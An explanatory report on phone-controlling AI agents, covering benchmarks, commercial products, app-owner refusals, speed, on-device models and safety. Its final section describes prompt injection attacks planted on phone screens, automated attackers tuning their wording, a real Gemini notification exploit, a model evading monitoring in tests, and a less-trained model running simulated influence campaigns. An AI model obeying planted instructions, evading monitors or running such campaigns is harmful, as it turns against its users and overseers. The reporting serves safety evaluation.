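On a desktop, an agent can switch between running commands and using the screen within one task. According to the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, commands made up 40.7% of the agent's actions on OSWorld-Verified and 55.1% on OSWorld 2.0. The agent used at least one command in 92.0% and 98.2% of tasks, respectively. It typically used commands to process files and data, and the screen for visual work or controls specific to a program.

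The screen is also useful for checking what a command has done. In one bookkeeping task, an early version of Qwen-UI-Agent used a command to extract the text of a receipt and recorded the payment as income. After reinforcement learning, the agent opened the image, saw that the payment was an expense and entered it correctly. The share of attempts in which it changed something by command and then inspected the result on the screen rose from 40.2% to 52.4%. The training did not explicitly reward combining commands with use of the screen.

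Yan and colleagues trained the phone agent OpenMobile-2 to combine taps with calls to functions inside apps. They built more than 300 functions into over 50 apps, most of which imitate commercial apps. Calling a function changes the same data as the matching taps, and the agent can call an app's functions only while that app is open.

An agent can combine function calls with screen actions to buy a flask in a copy of the shopping app Taobao. It can call one function to search for the flask, another to read its details and a third to put it in the cart. A fourth function opens the confirmation page but doesn't place the order, so the agent must complete the payment through the screen.

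The next table gives success rates on the same 215 tasks in these imitation apps, with and without the functions.

| Model | Taps only (%) | Taps and functions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 19.5 | 16.3 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 18.6 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.5 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, trained on taps | 54.9 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, trained on both | 55.3 | 65.6 |

Functions helped little before the model was trained to use them, and they may even have hurt UI-Venus. After training on both taps and functions, the 27B model scored 10.3 points higher (22 more tasks) with functions than without them, and needed 5.8 fewer steps on average. It was trained on 18% more recordings than the model trained only on taps, but the two scored almost the same when limited to tapping, so the larger gain seems to come from learning to use functions rather than from extra training in general.

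Some of that skill carried over to unfamiliar functions. On MobileWorld's 40 tasks with external MCP tools, the 27B model completed 18 after training on both methods and 14 after training on taps alone. A 9B version completed 11 and 5, respectively, though 40 tasks is a small sample.

Yan and colleagues then tried reinforcement learning, doubling the reward for successful attempts that included at least one function call. The bonus applied even where a tap would have worked just as well. Functions added 10.3 points before this stage and 9.8 after it, so the bonus doesn't appear to have made them more useful.

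### ARTEMIS and outside agents

Google's ARTEMIS project connects coding agents to real Android phones. Legouge (2026) reports in *Ce projet de Google transforme votre smartphone Android en terrain de jeu* that Claude, Codex or OpenClaw can use it to carry out a series of actions on a phone through MCP. CodeKK reproduces the project's set-up instructions, which require an emulator or a phone with USB debugging switched on. A start-up script installs ADB and offers to add the MCP server to the user's coding tools.

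ARTEMIS makes it easier for a general-purpose model to use a phone, but it still works through the screen. The user types a request in the coding tool, and the software operates the phone's interface. According to KOCPC, it looks for unexpected pop-ups a few milliseconds before each action and can send several taps in quick succession to catch controls that soon disappear. It is mainly for testing apps, and a run ends with a report of faults and performance measurements.

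### What this changes in the comparison

Screen-only scores can understate how useful a general-purpose model is on a phone. Opus 4.7 often misses small targets unless it can zoom in, but it completed 71.8% of AndroidWorld using commands. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 completed 63.8% through the screen in a comparison by vivo. The harnesses differ, and the MobileWorld scores for Opus 4.7 show the opposite pattern, so it is uncertain how much screen-only scores understate a model's usefulness.

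Many GUI-specialised models would benefit less from these other methods. Alibaba tested several models on command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.0) and function calling (BFCL-v4).

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (%) | BFCL-v4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-UI-Agent | 50.1 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 71.3 |
| UI-Venus-1.5-30B-A3B | 3.2 | 19.8 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 0.0 | 32.7 |

The specialised models GUI-Owl and UI-Venus do well on AndroidWorld but can barely use a command line. Qwen3.5-27B, a general-purpose model, is much better at the command line. All three are open-weight, so if phones came to rely more on commands and functions, whether a model is specialised or general-purpose might matter more than whether it is open-weight or proprietary. Specialised models don't have to be weak at the command line, though. Qwen-UI-Agent, whose training included general and command-line work as well as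 tapping, scores higher than Qwen3.5-27B on both AndroidWorld and the command-line test.

Using commands would also let some text-only models work as phone agents. The downloadable version of Qwen3.8-Max can't read a screenshot but could in principle read the output of ADB, though none of these tests includes that model.

For now, these possibilities matter mostly on emulators and developers' phones. Commercial apps rarely let agents act except through the screen, and AppFunctions helps only where an app's maker provides a function. A shop that earns money from advertisements in its app may have little reason to let an agent skip them. An agent meant to work with whatever apps people have installed still needs to be good at using the screen.

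## What can the phone agents now on sale do, and what limits them?

The phone agents on sale in late 2026 can fill a shopping cart, compare ride prices or repeat an old order, but they leave the payment to the user. Google's Gemini does this on recent high-end Android phones, and ByteDance's Doubao assistant does it on a single Chinese phone. There is no sign that either uses an open-weight model. Both operate apps through the screen, but neither is allowed to use every app. Gemini can use only the apps on a list Google keeps, and Doubao does not operate 151 apps whose owners have refused it access. For now, access to apps seems to limit these products at least as much as the models' abilities do.

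| Product | Status | Where | Apps | Left to the user | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini screen automation | In beta since March 2026 | US, South Korea, UK, India, Japan | 114 on Google's list, some not yet working | Sign-in, passwords, final payment | A proprietary Gemini model, version unconfirmed |
| Doubao Phone Assistant | On sale since September 2026, phone control in beta | China, on the nubia NaviX Ultra | Apps whose owners haven't refused | Payment | Unconfirmed |
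| ChatGPT phone controls | Test code only, November 2026 | Not released | Calls, texts, music, reading the screen | Granting permissions | Unconfirmed |

### Gemini on Android

Google began with six American apps for rides, food and coffee, including Uber and Starbucks. Siddiqui (2026) read Google's list of supported apps off Android phones for *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*. By 12 November the list had grown to 114 apps, plus 20 test entries. In India, Gemini can't operate the delivery apps Swiggy and Zepto because they aren't on the list, though their rivals Zomato and Blinkit are. Microsoft Word and Outlook are also listed, but Gemini can't yet operate them through their screens.

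*Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the feature reached the UK, India and Japan on 10 November. Users must be 18 or over and have a recent premium phone, such as a Pixel 10 or 11 or a Samsung Galaxy S26.

According to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, Gemini may first ask for missing details and show a plan. It then opens the app in a virtual phone, a separate screen that runs in the background on the real phone, so the user can do something else. The user can watch, stop the task or take over at any point. Gemini hands control to the user for passwords, payment details, sign-ins and the final step of a purchase, and it aims to ask before it sends a message or changes a delivery address.

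Two journalists tested Gemini on everyday errands. Siddiqui asked it to order a meal from a nearby restaurant on Zomato. Gemini got itself out of a dark mode settings screen, found the restaurant and the dish, chose the portion size and stopped at the payment. *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10* (Singh, 2026) reports that Gemini compared the prices of Uber rides to the airport and confirmed that none included a surcharge for high demand. Gemini also added groceries on Blinkit and repeated an old coffee order on Zomato, though these tasks took some back-and-forth.

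Google's help page doesn't name the model behind the feature. Schmid's *Control an Android Phone with Gemini 3.5 Flash Computer Use* describes how developers can control a phone with Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model available only as a service, but the Gemini app may use a different one. Engadget's *Gemini Intelligence brings app automation to Android* reports that Google spent five months fine-tuning its agent on some of the most popular phone apps. Makers of proprietary agents seldom disclose this much about their training. The report is consistent with the idea that practice in commercial apps accounts for part of these agents' lead on real phones, but it doesn't show how much.

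### Doubao and the other makers

The Doubao Phone Assistant can book a car to the user's office by confirming the address, choosing a vehicle type and starting the order, according to *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* (Ma, 2026). Its more ambitious function, which taps through several apps in a row, is still in beta. ByteDance makes its own models, including Seed 2.1 Pro, which is available only as a service and did very well on the real-phone tests. It is unconfirmed which model runs the assistant.

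Among other phone makers, vivo and Xiaomi have published research on phone agents, but it is unconfirmed whether the phones they sell use the models in those papers. Honor has instead arranged authorised access to some functions of WeChat. Apple's Siri has long relied on App Intents, functions that developers build into their own apps.

OpenAI hasn't released anything comparable for Android. Mehta and AssembleDebug (2026), in *ChatGPT is eyeing Gemini’s job on Android*, found text in a version of the ChatGPT app about placing calls, reading and sending text messages, pausing music and reading the screen. The text doesn't mention tapping through other apps, and according to one line, the music control can't open an app or choose a new song. If OpenAI ships these features, ChatGPT would gain a set of phone functions but still do less than a GUI agent.

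Some products sold as agents for Android don't operate the phone. Anthropic's Claude Duet and Meta's Muse run on virtual machines in the cloud, so they keep working when the phone is off (Grush, 2026, *5 AI agents you can actually use on Android in 2026*). Duet connects to services such as Gmail and Slack but can't change the phone's settings.

### How well do they work?

None of these makers appears to have published a success rate for its product. Google lists mistakes that Gemini might make, such as ordering the wrong quantity, buying something without permission or declaring a task finished before it is, but doesn't say how often they happen. It holds the user responsible for them.

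The journalists' tests are too few and too selective to show how often Gemini succeeds. It completed all four errands described above, but even if these were a random sample of what people ask for, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate would run from 51% to 100%. They weren't random, since each journalist chose a task that the feature was built for.

Benchmark scores are a poor substitute for success rates measured on the product itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 86.2% of the tasks in Alibaba's test on real phones, but Google's product may use a different model and certainly uses a different harness. The product's job is also easier in some ways, because it covers fewer apps and the user checks the order before paying, when a wrong item takes only a minute to fix. It would be more useful for Google to publish, for each app, the share of requests that reach the checkout correctly without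 help.

### Who may build an agent into a phone?

On Android, Gemini operates apps through a system called Computer Control. According to Google's *Android Computer Control*, an assistant requests a session for up to six apps, to use one after another. The phone asks the user for permission, opens the apps on a virtual display, and lets the assistant take screenshots and send taps, swipes and text. Only one session can run at a time.

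Apps need no changes to work with Computer Control, but an assistant needs a special permission that is available only if the phone's maker has preinstalled it. An independent developer therefore can't use this route, even with a good open-weight model. The alternatives, which researchers use, are Android's accessibility service and a connection meant for developers, but both are a lot to expect of an ordinary user. A phone maker, however, could preinstall an agent built on any open-weight model whose licence allows it. Open weights are thus of more immediate use to companies like vivo and Motorola than to a small software firm, at least for agents that operate other companies' apps.

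In Google's description, the user gives permission and the assistant's maker decides which apps to include. The description doesn't include getting the app owner's agreement. In China, app owners have insisted on having a say in whether their apps are included.

### The dispute over the Doubao phone

ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE released the first Doubao phone, the nubia M153, on 1 December 2025 as a technical preview. The owner could ask for a milk tea, and the assistant would go through a delivery app up to the payment. 符 (2026), in *突发！豆包想操纵手机，被腾讯和阿里们集体“封杀*, a Chinese business commentary, gives the sequence of events that followed:

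- From 2 December, WeChat logged out some users after the assistant had operated it.
- On 3 December, Doubao withdrew the ability to operate WeChat.
- Taobao and other apps then obstructed logins or asked users to prove they were human, and some banking apps displayed warnings.
- On 5 December, Doubao restricted automation in finance apps, games and apps that pay users for their activity.

WeChat's owner, Tencent, denied taking any special action and suggested that the phone had triggered existing security controls. That is plausible, because fraud-detection software checks for the rapid, regular tapping that an agent produces. If so, an agent can lose access to an app without anyone deciding to ban it.

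ByteDance introduced the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP) for the consumer version of Doubao Phone Assistant in September 2026. It lets developers refuse automation for a whole app or for certain pages or actions, and TechNode's *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls* (2026) reports that Doubao promised to respect their choices. When the 30-day consultation ended in October, 151 apps had refused, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao* (2026).

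| Owner or affiliate | Apps that refused |
|---|---|
| Tencent | 65 |
| Alibaba | 23 |
| Kuaishou | 14 |
| Meituan | 11 |
| Others, including banks and phone networks | 38 |

符 counted 155 apps, though the number changes a little from week to week. They include WeChat, Taobao and the payment service Alipay, which many people in China use daily. Owners of the Doubao phone can still open all of them by hand.

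The list gives no reasons. 吕 (2026), in *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列*, suggests that the reasons differ by type of app. Social apps hold private messages, shops would have to settle who is responsible for a mistaken order, banks need to verify identity, and competitive games ban automated play as cheating. Tencent's rules for its games forbid any unauthorised third-party software. In late September, some owners of the new phone were logged out of Tencent's game Honor of Kings, although Doubao denied having operated the game. The cause is still unconfirmed.

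Competition is probably a reason too. 符 argues that if people ask an assistant to find them a good phone, they no longer start in Taobao, and Taobao loses control over what they see first. The makers of the chatbots DeepSeek and Kimi have also refused to let agents operate their apps, even though they have few orders or payments to protect. Kimi's maker, Moonshot AI, lets anyone download its models but doesn't let another company's agent operate its app.

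Because of these refusals, benchmark scores can overstate what products can do. The photo and lifestyle app Xiaohongshu (rednote), which accounts for 30 of AndroidDaily's 350 tasks, is on the list of refusals, as is the map app Amap. An agent that could look up an address in Amap, find a café and summarise posts about it on Xiaohongshu would score well on a benchmark, but the Doubao phone isn't allowed to do most of this.

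### What courts and regulators have decided

The underlying question, which Chinese lawyers call "double authorisation", is whether an app's owner must also agree when a user has authorised an agent to operate the app. Most speakers at a Fudan University seminar thought the owner's agreement was unnecessary, according to *你的AI助手要被App挡在门外？* (宁, 2026). They regarded the agent as the user's tool and its taps as the user's own, but made an exception for sensitive areas such as payments. Zhai Wei, a law professor, argued that a dominant platform that shuts out agents without good reason could be breaking competition law. Jiang Guoqiang, a practising lawyer, replied in effect that dominance is hard to prove in a Chinese court.

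An American court has used similar reasoning. Amazon had obtained a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop on Amazon for its user. In summer 2026 the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the injunction and sent the case back. According to 宁, the court considered that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's servers. The ruling concerned a computer-crime law and a temporary order. It neither obliges Amazon to make its shop easy for agents to use nor stops a company from blocking them by technical means.

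Industry contacts in Beijing told a writer for Lawfare that Chinese officials were watching how the Doubao phone was used before deciding how to intervene. In May 2026 three Chinese agencies issued general guidelines on AI agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes them as a way to promote agents as well as standardise them.

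More specific rules followed on 6 November, when the industry ministry published a notice on phones, tablets and wearables with preinstalled agents. According to 周's summary for the Xinhua news agency, *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026), makers must assess the risks of such devices, and the tests a device must pass before connecting to a Chinese network will cover agents. Before a maker adds or changes an agent through a software update, experts must evaluate the plan. Agent developers must also publish which phone models they support, according to 东方财富网's *智能体终端准入新规落地 端侧AI迈入全链条合规时代* (2026).

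The notice also encourages app developers to declare whether they accept agents. This is close to what Doubao's protocol already does, and it gives app owners more say than the Fudan speakers wanted. It is less clear what happens when a developer declares nothing. Doubao treats this as consent and plans to extend automation gradually to apps that haven't refused. If a rule required developers to opt in, Doubao's assistant could operate very few apps.

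### Interfaces that app owners control

An app owner who doesn't want agents tapping through the app can offer them a separate interface. According to 符, WeChat began letting developers of mini-apps open their services to AI in June 2026, with JD.com, Meituan and KFC among the first to test it. Meituan doesn't let Doubao tap through its app but is testing the WeChat interface, which suggests that it objects less to agents in general than to those it has no agreement with. In the United States, Walmart offers agents a gateway to its shop, while Amazon has declined to do so, according to Grush.

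Google is pursuing both methods. In October it previewed a platform for developers to connect their apps to Gemini (Diaz, 2026, *'Connected Apps Platform' preview for devs, but users are getting more, too*). If an app has such a connection, Gemini uses it instead of the screen. Singh found that this worked perfectly with Google's own services, but that other companies' connected apps were more frustrating to use than screen automation. Gemini can use only the functions that an app's owner chose to include in the connection, while the screen has to offer everything a customer needs.

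### How long does a task take?

Today's agents are often slower than a person. Sui and colleagues timed each step in AndroidDaily. The table uses their averages to estimate how long a 28-step task would take, since that is the typical length in MobileWorld.

| Model | Seconds per step | 28 steps (minutes) | AndroidDaily success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.0 | 14.0 | 58.6 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B-Think | 25.6 | 11.9 | 21.6 |
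| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.7 | 6.9 | 62.0 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 9.7 | 4.5 | 45.4 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 2.6 | 1.2 | 9.7 |
| Step-GUI-30A3 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 29.7 |

The small specialised models are much faster, but a phone could not run them at these speeds. Sui and colleagues ran the downloadable models on H20 data-centre chips. The times for the proprietary models include sending each request to the maker's service and waiting for the answer.

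Speed can partly make up for a low success rate, but an agent tends to fail at the same point each time it repeats a task, and a failed attempt may leave the wrong things in the cart. If failures were instead random and easy to notice, repeating a task until it worked would take, on average, about 3 minutes with Step-GUI (0.9 minutes per attempt ÷ 0.297 success rate) and about 11 with Gemini 3 Flash (6.9 ÷ 0.62).

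Taking seven minutes is less of a problem when the agent works in the background, as Gemini does, because the user doesn't have to watch the phone. The user still has to come back to pay, and a ride's price may have changed by then.

#### When the screen moves before the tap

Slowness also causes mistakes. In an example from Sui and colleagues, an agent has to choose a cinema from a list. It correctly locates the cinema in a screenshot, but while it is still computing, the app inserts an AI-generated answer above the list and pushes everything down. The agent taps the cinema's old position and opens something else. It then has to recognise the wrong page and go back, which takes more slow steps. Sui and colleagues consider delay the main cause of failure for the strongest models.

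A simple model shows why a few seconds matter. Suppose that something on the page moves once a minute on average, at random times. The chance that it moves during a delay of *d* seconds is

1 − e^(−*d*/60)

This is 22% for a delay of 14.7 seconds and 3% for 2 seconds. Real pages change mostly in the first seconds after they open, so a fast agent may tap too early. Waiting briefly for the page to settle would help both fast and slow agents. The harness can also take a second screenshot just before the tap and cancel the tap if the target has moved, without calling the large model again. Google's ARTEMIS makes a similar check for pop-ups.

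#### What it costs

The agent sends at least one screenshot at every step, and most harnesses send several. If each screenshot takes 2,500 tokens and the harness sends up to the last five, a 28-step task uses about 325,000 image tokens. At $1 per million input tokens, those images cost about 33 cents per task, before any discount for repeated input and excluding the cost of the model's output.

Users don't pay by the task, but Google limits their daily requests. When Gemini's task feature reached the Pixel 10 in the United States, free users got about five requests a day and subscribers to Google's Ultra plan got up to 120, according to Android Central's *Gemini on the Pixel 10 can now handle tasks* (2026). The free limit is hardly enough for someone to rely on the feature.

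### Running the model on the phone itself

Gemini's virtual phone runs on the user's device, but the model may run elsewhere. An agent whose model runs in a data centre has to send it the contents of the screen, which may include messages and addresses, and the agent stops working without a connection. A model on the phone avoids both problems and has no charge per task, but it has to fit into the phone's memory and run on a processor far slower than a data centre's.

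In *MobiInfer*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured what this takes with two open-weight agents, MAI-UI-2B and GELab-Zero-4B, on three Android phones. They ran the models first with standard software for phones and then with their own, which uses three methods to avoid unnecessary work.

The first method changes the order of the input. A model can reuse its earlier calculations only up to the first token that has changed, so if the screenshot comes early, the model has to reprocess everything after it at each step. MobiInfer therefore puts the instructions, the list of actions and the user's request first, and the screenshot and other changing details last.

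The second method shrinks the vocabulary. The models have a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, but only 14,162 of them appeared anywhere in a set of more than 7,000 recordings of agents at work. The vocabulary tables made up about a third of the model's weights, so removing most of the unused entries saves a lot of memory. Tokens for single bytes remain, so the model can still spell out an unusual name.

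In the third method, MobiInfer predicts the next few words from earlier outputs, and the model checks them all at once. This works because agents write in a fixed format and repeat themselves. MobiInfer never predicts the action, the coordinates or the text to type, since a mistake there would make the agent do the wrong thing on the phone.

| Model and tasks | Standard software (seconds per task) | MobiInfer (seconds per task) |
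|---|---|---|
| MAI-UI-2B, AndroidWorld | 86 | 40 |
| MAI-UI-2B, shopping tasks | 833 | 186 |
| GELab-Zero-4B, AndroidWorld | 137 | 57 |
| GELab-Zero-4B, shopping tasks | 1,277 | 237 |

The overall success rate fell only from 58.1% to 57.7%. On a OnePlus 13, the 2B model's peak memory use dropped from 4.0 to 2.7 gigabytes, and its files shrank from 3.3 to 2.3 gigabytes. A recent phone can manage that much memory use, though Android may have to close other apps.

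A five-step task took 42 seconds on the phone with MobiInfer, or about 8.5 seconds a step, which is less than the cloud-based Gemini 3 Flash needed per step in AndroidDaily. Each additional step took about 9 seconds, so 28 steps would take at least four minutes. The AndroidWorld averages in the table probably understate how long typical tasks take, because they are close to the time for five steps, whereas Kong and colleagues counted 14 steps per task with a different agent.

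Few measurements of energy use exist, so these figures are rough estimates. If a phone draws 5 watts while the model is computing and has a 19 watt-hour battery, a common size, a 40-second task would use 0.3% of the battery. A shopping task would use about 6% with the standard software and 1.4% with MobiInfer. The battery could easily handle a few errands a day, but an agent that worked for hours would drain it, and heat would slow the phone's processor well before then.

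Accuracy is the larger obstacle. With the standard software, the 2B model completed 42.3% of the phone tasks that Chen and colleagues collected themselves. Larger models do better but soon become too big for a phone's memory. At one byte per parameter, as in these tests, a 9B model needs about 9 gigabytes for its weights alone, and a 27B model needs about 27. Good phones have 12 to 16 gigabytes for everything they run. Kimi K3, which matched the best proprietary services on MobileWorld, has files hundreds of times larger than the 2B model's.

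Google and ByteDance can shrink their proprietary models, Gemini and Seed, and install them on phones, but anyone else who wants to run a model on a phone needs a small open-weight one. These models succeed less often. PhoneBuddy, with 4B parameters, completed only about half of the tasks in Alibaba's real-phone test, far fewer than Seed 2.1 Pro. For someone who wants to keep bank messages off a company's servers, a slower, less reliable agent may still be acceptable for simple errands, provided that any failure comes before it pays for anything.

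## What does the gap imply for the safety of deployed agents?

Open-weight phone agents trail proprietary ones in safety as well as in skill, at least when the danger is obvious. In a test from May 2026, when the next tap could spend money, grant a permission or further a harmful request, the leading proprietary models chose the safe action about 60% of the time, compared with 10–37% for the open-weight models. But both kinds often obeyed instructions that an attacker had planted on the screen. The newest proprietary models resist such attacks much better, but the evidence comes from their makers' reports and covers desktops and browsers, not phones.

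### Choices at risky moments

An agent can buy the wrong thing or message the wrong person even if nobody attacks it. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents at 700 risky moments from real use of more than 130 apps in China. In one, the user wants to download a song and the screen shows a subscription page. Tapping the subscribe button is unsafe, and asking the user before paying is safe. Tapping something irrelevant also does no harm, but only because the agent missed the decision.

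The table covers the 684 moments that software could score. The last column counts only the attempts in which the agent did something relevant.

| Model | Access | Ordinary phone use (%) | Safe (%) | Unsafe (%) | Nothing useful (%) | Safe share of relevant actions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Proprietary | 62.9 | 62.0 | 10.4 | 27.6 | 85.7 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | Proprietary | 58.7 | 59.2 | 14.2 | 26.6 | 80.7 |
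| Claude Opus 4.6 | Proprietary | 53.0 | 57.9 | 7.9 | 34.2 | 88.0 |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | Open-weight | 52.8 | 15.9 | 34.8 | 49.3 | 31.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open-weight | 48.7 | 37.3 | 24.6 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| MAI-UI-8B | Open-weight | 48.7 | 17.4 | 28.5 | 54.1 | 37.9 |
| GELab-Zero-4B | Open-weight | 47.9 | 10.5 | 41.5 | 48.0 | 20.2 |
| AutoGLM-9B | Open-weight | 26.7 | 19.0 | 9.5 | 71.5 | 66.7 |

Skill explains part of the difference, since an agent that can't find the right button can't choose well. But Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5, from the team behind GUI-Owl, are level on ordinary phone use and far apart in the last column. (The researchers scored Claude's taps more leniently on the ordinary tasks, so the two may not be quite level.)

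Tang and colleagues conclude that skill doesn't reliably predict safe choices, because its correlation with the last column is only 0.24. That figure depends heavily on AutoGLM-9B, by far the weakest agent, whose few relevant actions were mostly safe. Among the other seven models, the correlation is about 0.71. More skilled agents may well tend to choose more safely, with large exceptions, but eight models are too few to be sure.

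Much of the open-weight models' poor performance comes from failing to stop when they should. In the 102 moments where both the safe and the unsafe choice were taps, 80% of MobileAgent 3.5's relevant actions were safe, not far below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 87.5%. Its low overall score must therefore come mainly from moments that call for a different action, such as asking the user or refusing.

### Private data

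An agent can also leak data while doing what the user asked. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, tested 15 agents that work across email, calendars and to-do lists. Their scenarios target three mistakes: picking up private items next to the right one on the screen, answering a vague request with far too much information, and sending something to a person who shouldn't see it. Twelve agents leaked data in more than half the scenarios, and the average leakage was 67.9%. The rate in everyday use is probably lower, because the scenarios target known weaknesses.

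*Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (2026) studies harmless tasks in imitation phone apps, where software can check every entry in a form. The agents' most persistent failure was filling in personal details that the form marked as optional. Blocking access to the data wouldn't solve this, because an agent often needs the same details for another field or task.

A single leakage rate can also hide differences in how serious the leaks are. *Mind the Third Eye!* (2025), for example, rates financial credentials and precise location as highly sensitive, and additions to a shopping cart as much less so.

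### Instructions planted on the screen

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts an instruction where the agent will read it, such as in an email or a social media post, and the agent treats it as part of its task. *MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes 142 tasks with planted instructions, built on the MobileWorld emulator. The user's request is always harmless. Software checks whether the planted instruction took effect, for example whether a message went to the attacker's address, and a judge model decides unclear cases.

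| Model | Access | Tasks in which it never reached the planted text | Obeyed at least partly, of tasks that reached it (%) | Obeyed at least partly, of all 142 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Proprietary | 12 | 66.9 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Open-weight | 18 | 51.6 | 45.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open-weight | 24 | 49.2 | 40.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Proprietary | 22 | 47.5 | 40.1 |
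| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | Open-weight | 36 | 44.3 | 33.1 |
| MAI-UI-8B | Open-weight | 53 | 40.4 | 25.4 |

MAI-UI-8B looks safest in the last column largely because in 53 tasks it got lost before reaching the attack. With those attempts excluded, only Gemini 3 Pro clearly stands out. The other five rates lie within about 11 points of one another, and each has a standard error of about five points. The test therefore shows no general advantage for either open-weight or proprietary models. *MIRAGE* (2026) likewise found that all five of its agents were vulnerable, and that vulnerability varied less by model than by app or by the attacker's aim.

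A difference does appear with crude attacks. *MobileProbe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran 83 attacks in 12 apps, first with generic wording from earlier tests. These succeeded 34.5% of the time against the open-weight GUI-Owl-1.5-8B and 6.8% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the attacks only aimed to make the agent fail its task, which a weak agent may do anyway. But the gap was just as clear in the attacks that used fake dialogs, where success meant tapping "accept". Those succeeded 27.4% of the time against GUI-Owl and 2.6% against Gemini.

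The team then let an automated attacker watch each agent at work and revise its wording for up to 15 rounds. The attack success rate rose to 85.1% against both models. This is close to a worst case, because a real attacker seldom knows the task or sees the agent's steps. But an attacker can get closer to these conditions with a downloadable model by practicing on it in private. Attempts against a hosted model pass through its maker's servers, where someone may notice them.

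Attacks of this kind have also worked on a product. The security company SafeBreach found that message notifications could lead Google's Gemini assistant on Android to take actions its user hadn't approved (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications*). According to IT之家's *谷歌Gemini语音助理曝漏洞* (2026), the user thought they were agreeing to something harmless, and Gemini took this as consent to the attacker's request. Attackers could, for example, control smart home devices or change phone numbers in the user's contacts.

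### Does a more capable agent resist better?

In *MobileWorldSafety*, the agent that most often reached the planted text also obeyed it most often. A weak agent has some protection because it often fails before reaching such text, but it loses that protection as it improves. Chen and colleagues also report that reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more vulnerable, but the difference (57.9% with reasoning, 51.2% without) is only about one standard error.

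Later proprietary models show that more capable models aren't necessarily more vulnerable. Several developers test new models against a set of prompt injection attacks from the security company Gray Swan and publish the results in safety documents called system cards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in 8.5% of cases against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% against the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained Astra against an automated attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports 1.0% for that model on a nearly identical set, 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% for most other companies' models.

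Screen control remained Fable 5.1's weakest area in that test, at 4.1%. Gray Swan didn't test Qwen 3.8 on the screen-control scenarios, which matter most for a phone agent, so the comparison gives little evidence of how the leading open-weight models would do on them.

Anthropic's models have quickly become more resistant to attack. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026 a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was controlling a screen, and that 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. In September, an attacker tuned to Anthropic's screen-control tests succeeded against Fable 5.1 in two of 2,800 attempts. The two tests may differ in difficulty, but that probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

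Low attack success rates can rise again when the attacks change. In July, The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 on the Gray Swan test. By September it was 4.8%, after Gray Swan had added new attacks and Anthropic had changed the test conditions. In programming tasks, a stronger attacker raised the success rate against Fable 5.1 from 9.3% to 56.9% of attempts. All of those successes went through the older Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over when Anthropic's filters flag a possible cybersecurity risk, so this safeguard exposed users to the attacks.

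### Fraud, fake accounts and other misuse

In 195 of the risky moments that Tang and colleagues tested, the danger comes from the user, who gives a harmful instruction. GELab-Zero-4B, MobileAgent 3.5 and MAI-UI-8B took the safe action in at most 5.2% of these cases and carried on in 67–70%. The scoring is strict, since in many of these cases it counts any readable action except ending the task as unsafe, but the models still rarely refused.

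Anthropic tested its models' computer control with 112 requests for surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. Claude Mythos 5.1, which shares its weights with Fable 5.1, refused 85.7% of them without extra safeguards, and Opus 5 refused 93.8%. These tasks differ from the phone cases, but that probably doesn't explain such a wide contrast in results.

Further training can also remove a model's tendency to refuse. Anthropic made a version of Mythos 5.1 with less training to refuse and had it run two political influence campaigns on simulated social media, where it had to create accounts and cope with bans. It scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, while the fully trained model refused. Because the audience was simulated, the result can't show whether real people would have believed the campaigns, but it shows how much the model's restraint depends on training. Anyone who has a model's weights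 can retrain it to refuse less, so an open-weight model's refusal rate is little evidence of what a determined fraudster could do with it.

### Hosted models and downloaded ones

The maker of a hosted model can change it for everyone at once. SafeBreach reported the Gemini flaw to Google in August 2025. Google took about three months, until mid-November, to reduce the risk with a better content filter, but users didn't have to replace anything.

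Providers can also monitor their models in use. OpenAI does this for all outside use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, but its monitor may not catch everything, since Astra sometimes evaded monitoring in tests that told it to try. In Anthropic's browser tests, adding filters for planted instructions and a check on the agent's actions reduced successful attacks on Fable 5.1 from 2.6% of attempts to none. A provider can also restrict who gets a model, or withdraw it.

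None of this applies to a model that someone has already downloaded. If researchers find a flaw, the maker can publish a corrected version, but old copies keep working. On the other hand, outsiders can inspect the weights, test the model without permission and keep using a version they have checked. The maker would also find it hard to monitor a model that runs on the phone itself without reducing the privacy that running it there provides.

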